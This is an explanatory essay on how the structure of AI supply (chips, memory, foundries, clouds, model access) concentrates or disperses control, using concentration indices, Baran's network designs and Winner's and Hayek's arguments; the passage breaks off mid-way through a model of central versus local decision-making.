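# How the architecture of AI concentrates or disperses power

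## What do architecture, control and dependence mean here?

In debates about power, AI architecture means the arrangement of chips, data centres, models, access and legal control through which artificial intelligence reaches its users. Engineers also use the word for the internal design of a neural network, which is a separate subject. One company may run a model in a few very large buildings and answer requests from several continents, or thousands of people may run copies on their own computers. The arrangement affects how well hospitals, firms and ministries cope when a supplier fails, withdraws or receives an order to stop. It also affects how concentrated power is, meaning the extent to which a few actors can decide matters that affect many people, with little to check them.

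Public debate often confuses where the computing happens with who controls it. A model's maker may be able to switch it off overnight even if it runs on people's phones and so looks dispersed. Customers who use a seemingly centralised model in a distant data centre may be able to get the identical model from a dozen other companies.

### The layers of supply

Several businesses help deliver an AI model's answer to a user. Chips perform the arithmetic for training, which creates a model from data, and for inference, when the finished model produces answers. Data centres house the chips and supply power, cooling and network links. Hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, run data centres at the largest scale and rent capacity to others as cloud services. Trained weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model.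 Access consists of the accounts, licences and interfaces through which a customer reaches a running model, most often an API, which carries requests from the customer's software to the provider's machines. Applications are the products people open, and agents are programs in which a model plans and carries out multi-step tasks using other software.

*Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, divides the chain slightly differently, into compute (processing capacity), infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. It makes data a separate layer and does not list access. Access needs separate treatment when the question is power, because a provider can close an account without changing any chips or model weights. The bulletin also maps the positions of the twenty largest AI firms in the chain, which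 differ widely. The chipmaker TSMC mainly supplies computing inputs. OpenAI and Anthropic train frontier models, the most capable at a given time, but have little presence as sellers of chips or cloud capacity. Alibaba offers inference chips, a cloud and its own models.

Some layers are easier to disperse than others. In *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, Cruzes (2026) rates training as hard to move because thousands of chips must work in step at one site with enough power and cooling. He rates inference as moderately portable because operators can run copies in many locations, though preferably near users. These ratings are qualitative, but they give a reason to consider training and inference separately. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) describes infrastructure as a gatekeeping layer that determines who can build what, and on what conditions. How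 much control it gives in a particular case depends on whether builders have alternatives.

### Where a system runs and who controls it

Control here means the power to stop an AI system, alter it, watch what people do with it, or set its price, quotas and terms. An actor might alter a system, for instance, by substituting a new version or adding instructions that users never see. A control point is a place in the supply of AI from which one actor has any of these powers over everyone else's use.

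The table applies the tests to four common arrangements. Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps its weights private.

| Arrangement | Where it runs | Who can stop it | Who can alter it | Who can watch its use | Who sets the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model reached through an API | Provider's chosen data centre | The provider | The provider | The provider | The provider |
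| Device assistant that its vendor can change remotely | User's device | The vendor or the user | The vendor | The vendor, if the software reports back | The vendor |
| Open-weight model rented from any of many hosts | A host's data centre | Each host, for its own customers | Each host, on its own machines | The host in use | Hosts, in competition |
| Open-weight model on the user's own machine | User's machine | The user | The user | The user | No fee per request; the user pays for hardware and power |

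The device assistant and the rented open-weight model show that where a model runs does not determine who controls it. The vendor controls the assistant even though it runs on the user's device. The rented model runs on remote hardware, but a customer who dislikes one host's price or conduct can take the same weights to another. Even a user with a private copy depends on others, since that user still has to buy chips and has no claim on the developer's next model.

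Formal participation can hide a lack of control. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve African projects that evaluate AI systems. It distinguished authority over an evaluation's design from authority over its infrastructure, meaning the computing, data, funding and model access it needs. Evaluators were coded as having full authority over infrastructure only if no provider could withdraw these resources at its discretion, so free credits from a provider counted as partial. Projects with authority over design but none over infrastructure never reached more than partial independence. This result follows in part from the paper's definition of independence, which includes being able to repeat and sustain the tests. The coding rule is still a good one for AI generally, since access that somebody else can end at will falls short of control.

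The same distinction appears in discussions of AI sovereignty, which is a state's ability to keep using and governing the AI it needs without another state's permission. Cruzes contrasts legal sovereignty (jurisdiction, ownership, compliance) with operational sovereignty, the ability to observe a system, decide and act. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) uses a related distinction from Kereopa-Yorke and Praino between capacity, the material ability to access and operate AI, and autonomy, the ability to set and enforce rules for its use. It argues that a country can set the legal terms on which any provider's agent acts in its economy, whoever owns the model. That seems right, but although a law can bar a foreign model or impose conditions on it, it cannot by itself keep the model running if the supplier leaves. Storing data domestically does not solve this either, because the system may still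 depend on foreign clouds, APIs and pre-trained models, as *Sovereign AI* (2025) points out.

### Measuring concentration layer by layer

Economists commonly measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. It is the sum of the squared market shares, in per cent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring the market shares gives large firms extra weight. A market of very many small firms scores near zero, and a monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's page *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, the American competition agencies generally consider a market above 1,800 highly concentrated. They presume that a merger adding more than 100 points in such a market is likely to increase market power.

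Suppose four firms sell access to models, with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. The index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000, about the same as for a market with three and a third equal firms. If the two smallest merged, it would rise by 2 × 20 × 10 = 400 points. Suppose also that all four rent their computing from one cloud company. The index for model sales is still 3,000, but the index for the cloud capacity they use is 10,000. Spreading work over all four firms gives a customer some protection if one goes bankrupt but none if the cloud fails.

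Measured concentration depends on how the analyst defines the market. *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (Snyder, 2024) gives the example of Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, who told Congress in July 2020 that the company had less than 1 per cent of a $25 trillion market. Calculating the index for each layer of AI supply helps, but it still measures sales rather than power. The developer of a popular open-weight model served by many hosts may have less power over users than the developer of a closed model with half the market share. A firm that works in several layers is also counted separately in each, so no single index reflects its combined position.

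### Baran's three networks

*On Distributed Communications* (Baran, 1964), written at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, is a well-known Cold War engineering source for the idea that layout decides what survives a failure. Baran set out to design a communications network that would still work after an enemy attack. In a centralised network, every station connects to one hub, so losing the hub cuts off every station. A decentralised network links several hubs, each with its own stations, so it does not always rely on a single point, but losing a few hubs can still break it. In a distributed network, each station links to several neighbours in a mesh.

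Baran counted a station as surviving only if it escaped destruction and could still reach the largest group of other survivors. He measured connectivity by a "redundancy level", the number of links relative to the fewest that would join all the stations. In simulated attacks on a grid of 324 stations, a level of about three kept almost all the undestroyed stations connected, even after very heavy damage, and adding more links helped little. The network held up as attacks grew heavier, but past a certain point it deteriorated rapidly.

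The mesh was this tough because of its switching as well as its links. Each station kept a table of the shortest recent routes and immediately forwarded each message over the best free link, with no central controller. Baran compared an idealised version of this switching with a scheme that gave each pair of stations three separate paths fixed in advance. The fixed scheme lost much of its capacity when parts were even slightly unreliable, because stations could not choose new paths after damage. Likewise, an office with one named backup supplier has fewer options after a failure than one that can send its work to any host still running.

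The analogy is limited because Baran's stations were interchangeable relays that made their own routing decisions. A thousand data centres that all run whatever one company's update server sends them would be physically distributed but centrally controlled. Redundancy is also highly effective only when the spare parts fail more or less independently, as Baran (1962) stressed in *On Distributed Communications Networks*.

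### Winner on technologies and authority

Baran treated layout as a question of survival. The political theorist Langdon Winner asked whether it also helps determine who holds authority. The milder of the two claims in his *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) is that design choices can favour some groups over others even when nobody intends it. His best example is the mechanical tomato harvester developed at the University of California. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use one. The number of growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose. Winner knew of nobody who had argued that this was a plot.

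Winner's stronger claim is that some technologies are political by nature. He distinguished technologies that require a certain arrangement of power from those that are only "strongly compatible" with one. He argued that the atom bomb requires a rigid chain of command under any regime. Advocates of solar power claimed only that small, scattered panels suit local self-government. Winner doubted even that, and expected the effects of renewable energy to depend on the particular hardware and institutions. He also separated conditions inside a technical system from conditions in the society around it. A railway may need managers with firm authority over train movements, but that doesn't mean the country needs a government with similar authority. Winner still worried that habits of command would spread from technical systems to society.

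On these terms, training a frontier model resembles the railway because it uses a great deal of synchronised equipment, which favours unified management, at least inside the project. Running a finished model looks far more flexible. Winner wrote that one system can have both flexible and intractable parts. He drew his evidence from historical cases, and he conceded that whether a technology requires hierarchy is partly a judgement about what is practically necessary. His claim about timing, which needs less qualification, is that societies have the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, before equipment, investment and habit fix the early choices in place.

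### Dependence and cognitive infrastructure

Investment and habit also help turn use into dependence. A user depends on a supplier to the extent that losing it would stop or damage the user's work before a replacement could take over. A firm that drafts every letter with one model, but could change models in an afternoon, depends on it less than a clinic that consults a model twice a day through software it cannot alter. Redundancy reduces dependence by providing another way to do the work if one fails, such as a second provider, a downloaded model or staff who still know how to do it themselves. Lock-in, where switching is so difficult or expensive that the customer stays on worse terms, increases dependence. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, accordingly describes sovereignty as the ability to choose between alternatives, assess dependencies and switch where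 necessary. That is much easier than producing everything at home, so more countries could achieve it.

Dependence becomes a public matter when many institutions rely on the same services. Schieferdecker uses "cognitive infrastructure" for the technical, organisational and institutional resources that supply knowledge processing, planning and problem solving as reusable services at scale. Others use the term more broadly. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive Technologies* (2019) applied it to a group of technologies that included 5G networks, social media and connected appliances. Riva (2025), in *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure*, uses it for systems that filter what people see before they begin to deliberate. Shafiabady, in *As AI becomes cognitive infrastructure, policy-makers must govern for resilience*, worries that people who hand their reasoning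 to such systems will lose practice in it. Schieferdecker's sense is relevant when a service stops. Riva's concern with influence is relevant to the power to alter a service, since whoever changes a widely used model changes what many people read.

Whether AI already counts as infrastructure is open to argument. İbrahimov (2025), in *AI as Public Infrastructure*, argues that it is no longer a collection of separate tools. Riva uses criteria that Susan Leigh Star and Karen Ruhleder proposed in 1996, under which infrastructure sits inside other arrangements, builds on an installed base, embodies standards, and goes unnoticed until it breaks down. AI meets several of these criteria where it works inside office software or a hospital's records system. Riva offers illustrative stories and no data, but proposes collecting some by letting people get used to AI support, withdrawing it, and measuring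 what deteriorates. An institution could run the same test on its own operations, and the results would probably vary a good deal between departments.

Electricity, an older utility, does the same work whichever power station it comes from, but two AI models can give different answers to the same question. An office therefore has to test a backup model on its own work before relying on it as a backup.

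## How concentrated is the supply of AI, and why?

An office that wants a second AI model has several good ones to choose from, but there are fewer suppliers of the chips that models run on. One company designs the chips that provide about three-fifths of new AI computing power, and one manufacturer makes about nine-tenths of the most advanced chips.

Two market-research firms publish quarterly shares for the lower layers. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) covers foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, and Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) covers memory. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, publishes the fullest estimates for processors and their owners. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* reported Epoch AI's latest processor shares in November 2026, and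 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates who owns the chips. The last column of the table gives the resulting Herfindahl-Hirschman index. A market that scores above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated.

| Layer | What the shares measure | Shares | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundries | Revenue, April–June 2026 (TrendForce) | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% | about 5,350 |
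| High-bandwidth memory | Market share, April–June 2026 (Counterpoint Research) | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | about 3,900 |
| AI processors | Computing power shipped, April–June 2026 (Hindustan Times) | Nvidia 62.5%, Google 25.4%, Amazon 4.6%, AMD 4.1%, Huawei 3.2% | about 4,600 |
| Owners of AI compute | Computing power held, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | Google about 25%; five American hyperscalers together over 70% | roughly 1,150–1,500 |

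The bottom row is a range because the individual shares are approximate, and the calculation assumes that the remaining 30 per cent or so is split among many small owners. Even so, ownership of finished chips is clearly less concentrated than the business of making them.

### Machines, factories and memory

The AI supply chain is most concentrated in the equipment that prints circuits onto silicon. Leading-edge chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of EUV machines. The machines are scarce enough that customers of the memory maker SK Hynix have reportedly offered to pay for some of the ones it needs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

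TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, has been extending its lead over its competitors. Its share of foundry revenue rose from 64.4 per cent in 2024 to 69.9 per cent in 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026). Zeng (2026), of the research firm IDC, uses a wider definition of the industry that includes firms making chips of their own design, and expects TSMC's share to be 44 per cent in 2026. Both measures include chips for cars and washing machines, so neither is quite right for AI. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts TSMC's share of the most advanced chips at roughly 90 per cent.

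An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips vertically so that data can reach the processor very fast. Three companies make it. The memory industry had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s, and CNAS attributes the fall in their number to repeated gluts that bankrupted one firm after another. The three HBM makers still compete with each other. SK Hynix's share of the HBM market fell from 64 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 to 50 per cent a year later, while Samsung's more than doubled.

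Buyers are concentrated too. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon took nearly all the world's HBM in the second half of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and still take 80 to 85 per cent of TSMC's advanced packaging, which joins memory and logic. They used only about 11 per cent of leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, because phones and computers need those as well. AI firms could therefore get more wafers by outbidding phone makers. They can't get more HBM or packaging by outbidding other industries, because manufacturers already produce almost all of it for AI.

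Nvidia has supplied at least 58 per cent of the computing power shipped in AI processors in every quarter since the start of 2025. This figure comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which compares chips by their speed on paper, so real performance may differ, and counts deliveries, some of which wait months for installation. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge* reports an estimate by the bank JPMorgan that Nvidia has a smaller share, 39 per cent, of leading AI developers' agreements for future computing, down from more than 80 per cent in 2023–2025. Agreements can change before anyone delivers a chip, but a fall that large suggests that Nvidia's customers consider it replaceable. They are mostly replacing it with chips from Google, Amazon and AMD, but many of Nvidia's rivals depend on TSMC, as Nvidia does.

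### Owners, countries and users

The five hyperscalers in the table's last row are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Their combined share of the world's AI compute rose from 63 per cent at the start of 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. All but Meta rent capacity to others. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Amazon, Microsoft and Google as the three largest cloud companies and almost certainly the three largest AI clouds, but does not give each company's share of the AI rental market. It counts rented chips as belonging to the company that rents them out, which is why OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear among the owners.

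Counting by country is harder, because companies may own or rent chips abroad. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, a declining share. The estimate excludes smuggled chips and capacity they rent overseas. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives China 15 per cent and the United States 75. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* also places 90 per cent of frontier computing in the two countries, citing a June 2025 study of where large clusters are. China's domestic chip supply remains small. An American official said in 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, and CEPA, a Washington policy institute, reports that Huawei's target for 2026 is 600,000 units of its best processor.

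Other governments have responded by paying for their own capacity. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023. Spending is more concentrated than the projects are, with the United Arab Emirates and Japan accounting for nearly two-thirds of the investment that governments have disclosed, a total that mixes announced plans with money already spent. Nvidia supplies 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects in the index. More than three-fifths of projects name a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, though the proportion naming no foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent between April and August 2026. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 775 data centres outside the United States and concluded that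 building locally does not guarantee sovereignty if a foreign company runs the site. A national data centre full of Nvidia chips protects its owner if a cloud company closes the owner's account, but not if chip exports are halted.

Five frontier AI developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures use in "H100-equivalents", after Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Its central estimates for December 2025 are 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX). These estimates are very uncertain, especially DeepMind's, which could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million. Together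 the five used about 6 million, out of perhaps 12 to 16 million in operation worldwide. The rest run smaller developers' models, open-weight models, and the systems that choose what people see on Instagram, among other things.

Use by the public and by businesses is harder to measure. OpenAI serves around one billion people. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated in June that businesses supply 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, and that more than 1,000 of them have contracts worth over $1 million a year. None of these figures is a market share, and revenue is a poor substitute for one because the two companies have counted it differently. Both let cloud companies resell their models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic counts all the money from these sales as revenue, then pays the cloud company for the computing plus a cut. Before 2026 OpenAI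 counted only 20 per cent and did not pay for the computing, so the same sale would have added five times as much to Anthropic's revenue as to OpenAI's.

### Rivals as landlords, tenants and shareholders

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. It also designs chips that Anthropic uses, rents it data centres, resells its models and develops competing ones. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon recorded $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on its Anthropic holding in the first quarter of 2026. Estimates in June put the stake at a mid-to-high-teens percentage of the company, worth $135–160 billion. Google also holds a stake, supplies chips and cloud capacity, and competes with Anthropic through its Gemini models.

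OpenAI has spread its purchases across more suppliers. It has relied mainly on Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips, and has since signed with Google and Amazon. Meta owns more compute than OpenAI rents, but it has also rented capacity from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

The oddest case is SpaceX, which rents computing to a competitor. It built two data centres in Memphis, Colossus 1 and 2, to train its own models, but agreed in 2026 to rent all of the first and part of the second to Anthropic. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX's prospectus gives the price as $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side may cancel. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, equal to a quarter of all the computing that Anthropic used at the end of 2025. SpaceX can take this capacity back after whatever notice the contract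 requires. Anthropic can absorb such a loss better than most, because it has contracts with several suppliers. InterCapital, an investment firm, lists an Amazon agreement of more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts and another with Google and Broadcom for about 3.5 gigawatts.

Suppliers also lend their customers money or credit. Broadcom, which helps Google make its processors, has guaranteed $30 billion of a $35 billion deal through which Anthropic leases them. According to Forkast, a separate company buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic, and its senior lenders rely on Broadcom's credit rating instead of Anthropic's. AMD has committed up to $5 billion in equity investment alongside 2 gigawatts of its chips. Nvidia spent 58 per cent of its operating cash flow over three quarters on acquisitions and stakes in other companies, by JPMorgan's count. These arrangements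 let a young company obtain hardware it could not finance alone, but they also mean that a chipmaker in trouble could disrupt its customers' expansion plans.

The suppliers also depend on their customers. Nvidia has disclosed that its top four or five customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI, and several of them make competing chips. Mint's *Nvidia's trillion-dollar chip market has friends and foes closing in* notes that Amazon, still one of Nvidia's biggest buyers, says its own chip operation would bring in over $25 billion a year as a separate business. A cloud company that stopped hosting Anthropic would lose revenue and reduce the value of its shares in Anthropic. These ties make a sudden break expensive for both sides, and they give a handful of companies a financial interest in one another's success that competitors ordinarily lack.

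### Training as a fixed cost

Why did the industry take this shape? Part of the answer is ordinary economics. Developing a model costs the same whether ten people or a billion go on to use it. If development costs F, serving one user costs c, and there are N users, the average cost per user is

F ÷ N + c.

Press reports put OpenAI's spending on cloud computing in 2025 at $16 billion, and Epoch AI estimates that about half its compute went on research and training. That suggests OpenAI spent around $8 billion on development, excluding salaries, or $8 for each of a billion users. A competitor that spent as much but had 50 million users would need to recover $160 from each.

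Marciniak (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that a developer pays for a model before it knows whether the model will sell. It then pays again for the next one. A company that already owns a cloud platform and popular software can spread the cost over many products. This gives Google an advantage over a specialist laboratory.

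A growing market can support more competitors if the cost of entry stays the same, so fixed costs alone do not produce a market of three or four firms. But in AI, the cost of keeping up has risen along with revenue. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the year before.

The leaders' position is still vulnerable, because a follower that learns which of their experiments worked can skip the failures. Experiments used most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and final training runs used much less. This helps explain how developers with much smaller budgets stay close behind. In early 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the leaders by about four months, on the measure in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

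### Why it is cheaper to serve many people at once

Scale also lowers c, the cost of each answer. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For every token, the chip has to read the model's active weights from memory and run the calculation through them. Suppose that the active weights take up 100 gigabytes (GB) and that the memory delivers 4 terabytes, or 4,000 GB, a second. The chip can read the weights

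4,000 ÷ 100 = 40 times a second.

A lone user therefore gets at most 40 tokens a second, and the chip's arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for data. If the machine handles 100 people's requests together, it can read the weights once and add a token to all 100 answers. Each person still gets 40 tokens a second, while the machine produces up to 4,000. If the machine costs $4 an hour to run, a million tokens would cost about $28 with one user and 28 cents with a hundred.

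Processing many users' requests together, which engineers call batching, cannot go on reducing costs forever. One limit is processing speed. Each token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per active weight, so a model with 100 billion active weights needs about 200 billion operations per token. If each weight occupies one byte, a chip capable of 2,000 trillion operations a second can produce no more than 10,000 tokens a second. It reaches that ceiling with 250 users receiving 40 tokens a second each, and adding more users slows everyone down.

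Long conversations usually bring the limit closer. The model stores separate working data for each conversation and has to read all of it at every step. If that data takes up 1 GB per user, a batch of 100 requires reading 200 GB per step, so the machine runs 20 steps a second instead of 40 and its output halves to 2,000 tokens a second. Output stays below 4,000 however many users join, because each adds another gigabyte to read. The data also has to fit in memory. Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 GB, which would leave room for 188 such conversations alongside the 100 GB of weights.

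Mixture-of-experts models need more simultaneous users to run efficiently. They divide most of their weights into groups, called experts, and use only a few groups for each token. CNAS lists a South Korean national model, A.X K1, with 519 billion weights, of which 33 billion are active at a time. A hypothetical model might have 1,000 GB of weights and use 100 GB per token. A single user would still get 40 tokens a second. But a hundred users would call on different experts and might together need nearly the full 1,000 GB at every step. The machine would then complete four steps a second and produce 400 tokens, a tenth of the earlier total. Recovering the full saving would take about 1,000 simultaneous users, and giving each user 40 tokens a second would also require dividing the experts among ten machines.

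Efficient serving thus requires hundreds or thousands of people to use the same model at the same moment. Households and most offices don't have that many users, but a mid-sized hosting company can attract them. Larger operators can also keep their machines busy overnight by combining customers in different time zones. Batching is a strong reason to run models in data centres, but it does much less to explain why so few companies own the data centres, and it doesn't require the host to own the model.

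### Scarce chips and power

Newcomers could overcome many of these disadvantages if they could buy capacity freely, but in 2026 they have not been able to. TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand for its advanced production was about three times what it could supply. A new factory takes two to four years to build. CNAS reports that TSMC turned down requests for more capacity from Nvidia and Broadcom, and that it had sold the entire output of a planned fourth factory in Arizona before construction began. Some production is unavailable at any price because long-term contracts already cover it.

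A shortage this large favours buyers who can commit early to large orders. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in three months, largely to secure memory, according to Mint's *Google, Amazon, OpenAI are making AI chips*. TSMC also reserves capacity for customers with a long record of steady orders, such as Apple, even if they pay less. This makes sense for a manufacturer worried about a slump, but it makes it harder for new firms to get capacity.

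Past gluts reduced the memory industry to three producers and left those producers slow to expand. After the pandemic, customers ordered more chips than they needed, manufacturers expanded, and the orders then disappeared. Memory companies cut investment in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money, just as AI demand was taking off.

The shortage affects people outside the leading firms first. Congress approved $30 million through fiscal year 2026 to continue the National AI Research Resource, which gives American researchers computing time. CNAS calculates that companies invest about $23,000 in AI for every dollar of the programme's funding. In June 2026, a coalition of carmakers, medical-device manufacturers, retailers and others asked the American government to deal with shortages of memory chips, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*.

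Accounts differ on whether chips or electricity is the tighter constraint. CSIS's *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI* calls access to power by far the most pressing need. CNAS agrees that power was the usual bottleneck in 2024 and 2025 but thinks chips overtook it in 2026. The constraint also varies by company, since one may have sites but too few chips, while another is waiting to connect its chips to the grid. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* said that a contract for capacity is worth little until the building has permits and power.

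### Feedback

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes a cycle in which compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and customers' payments buy more compute. Anthropic's finances illustrate the last step. Its annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and its spending on compute reportedly rose from about $3 billion in that quarter to $6 billion in the next.

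If the leading companies keep growing faster than the rest of the industry, their share of AI compute will rise quickly. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that hold 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and expand it a third faster than everyone else each year. They would double their share in about two and a half years and hold around 80 per cent in five. The example is deliberately simple. Long before reaching that share, the two companies would run short of existing capacity to take over from others, and their growth would depend on how fast the world could build more. Total investment in AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

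Usage data is a less certain advantage. A provider can improve its training by learning from the questions people ask, the answers they reject and the tasks its agents fail to finish. Records of agents at work are probably the most valuable, because the provider can often check whether a program ran or a booking went through. But some business contracts forbid training on customers' data, and developers can create their own practice tasks. Marciniak's account is a review of other research and does not measure how much difference the data makes.

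Using AI to build better AI could also concentrate supply. A laboratory can use its newest model in its own research before releasing it to customers. If the model speeds up that research, the laboratory's lead grows, and its next model speeds up the research further. The strength of this effect depends on whether good ideas or computing time for experiments is scarcer. If computing time is scarcer, the advantage goes to whoever has the most chips, which would tie the feedback even more closely to the shortages described above.

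AI can also weaken an incumbent. Nvidia has long benefited from CUDA, the software that developers use to program its chips, because switching to another company's chips meant months of rewriting code. One AI developer told JPMorgan that preparing models for AMD's processors used to take six to twelve months and now takes three days, because newer AI models do the engineering. This is only one customer's report, but if others find the same, one of the industry's best-known forms of lock-in is disappearing.

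### How much competition is there?

Prices give mixed evidence about how concentrated supply is. The cost of getting an answer of a given quality has fallen, and Marciniak counts this, along with smaller models and rented capacity, among the developments that make entry easier. But the price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30 per cent in the early months of 2026. Answers can get cheaper while chips get more expensive because better software gets more answers out of each hour. Cheaper answers do not show that supply is dispersed, since a single efficient supplier could also cut prices to win users.

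Changes of leader are better evidence that no company's position is secure. OpenAI set off the boom in 2022. By June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 led OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 69.2 per cent to 58.6 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming, and Anthropic was growing faster than almost any company of its size had before. A customer unhappy with one provider's terms can switch when another takes the lead. But much the same few companies have competed for first place throughout, and they rent from the same few cloud providers.

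Musk's xAI, founded in 2023, became the fifth-largest user of compute among frontier developers within three years, so entry is possible for someone who can raise tens of billions of dollars. By 2026 its parent company was earning money by renting data centres to Anthropic and Google. In chips, Asianet Newsable's *Rival Chipmakers Reportedly Chip Away At Nvidia Customers Since Jensen Huang’s Exit* reports that OpenAI and Oracle have adopted Google's processors and that demand for AMD's is increasing, although industry executives still regard Google's as a second option and not a full replacement for Nvidia's. OpenAI has also introduced its own processor.

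Most of this new competition is in design, and another design adds little resilience if the same factory makes the chips. Two long-established manufacturers, Intel and Samsung, may therefore have the most potential to change the structure of supply. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), both released products made with 2-nanometre processes, the newest generation of manufacturing, in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC. Making AI processors by the million is much harder than being early with a laptop or phone chip, but if either company manages it, every chip designer will have an alternative to TSMC.

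## Does AI make central decision-making more efficient?

A few companies supply most AI chips and models, but their customers decide how to use them. A café chain could let one model at headquarters set every branch's menu, prices and shifts, or it could give each branch manager an AI assistant and leave the decisions to her. On a larger scale, economists have argued since the 1920s about whether a central planner could run an economy as well as many people deciding separately.

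### Hayek's knowledge problem

In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could direct an economy efficiently. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, replied that no board could have that information. He accepted that a panel of experts might hold the best scientific knowledge. But production also depends on what he called "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as an idle machine, surplus stock or a ship about to sail half empty. Hardly anyone except the people nearby knows these things.

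Hayek did not think people could simply report everything they knew about their local circumstances to the centre. Officials who compile statistics have to lump together goods that differ in location and quality, and a particular decision may depend on those differences. Circumstances also change daily, so a central board would often be using outdated information. He concluded that the "man on the spot" should decide.

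That person still needs to know how the decision fits with everyone else's, and Hayek thought prices provided that information. If a source of tin dries up, the price rises, and thousands of users economise on tin without receiving an order or knowing what happened. His case for dispersed decisions therefore holds only if much useful knowledge cannot reach the centre and prices give local people enough of the wider picture to act sensibly without central direction.

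### Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that sufficiently powerful AI undermines Hayek's conclusion that decisions should be made where the knowledge is. They say it can turn local know-how into data that can be sent elsewhere, and lets headquarters process far more data than human managers could. In workshop slides for the paper, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) give the underlying rule of organisation as "Co-locate knowledge and decision-making." AI may make it easier to follow this rule by moving knowledge to the decision-makers.

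The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés. All three put effort into things that no contract can specify in advance, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. They agree beforehand who will own the cafés, and afterwards they divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a formula that bases each party's share on what it adds to the groups it could join. A manager who owns her café could still earn something if talks with headquarters broke down. This raises her share, so she has more reason to make the effort.

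Suppose only the manager can hold her local knowledge, and a café is worthless without it. If headquarters owns the building, it gains no extra incentive, and the manager loses her fallback. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig prove that total surplus is higher if she owns the café, which restates Hayek's conclusion in terms of property.

Now suppose that AI can copy her knowledge to headquarters. Let λ be the number of times more valuable extra effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together. Let α, between 0 and 1, measure local autonomy, meaning the share of the value of her extra effort that a manager could obtain without headquarters. Central ownership produces the larger surplus if

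λ > 1 + 3α.

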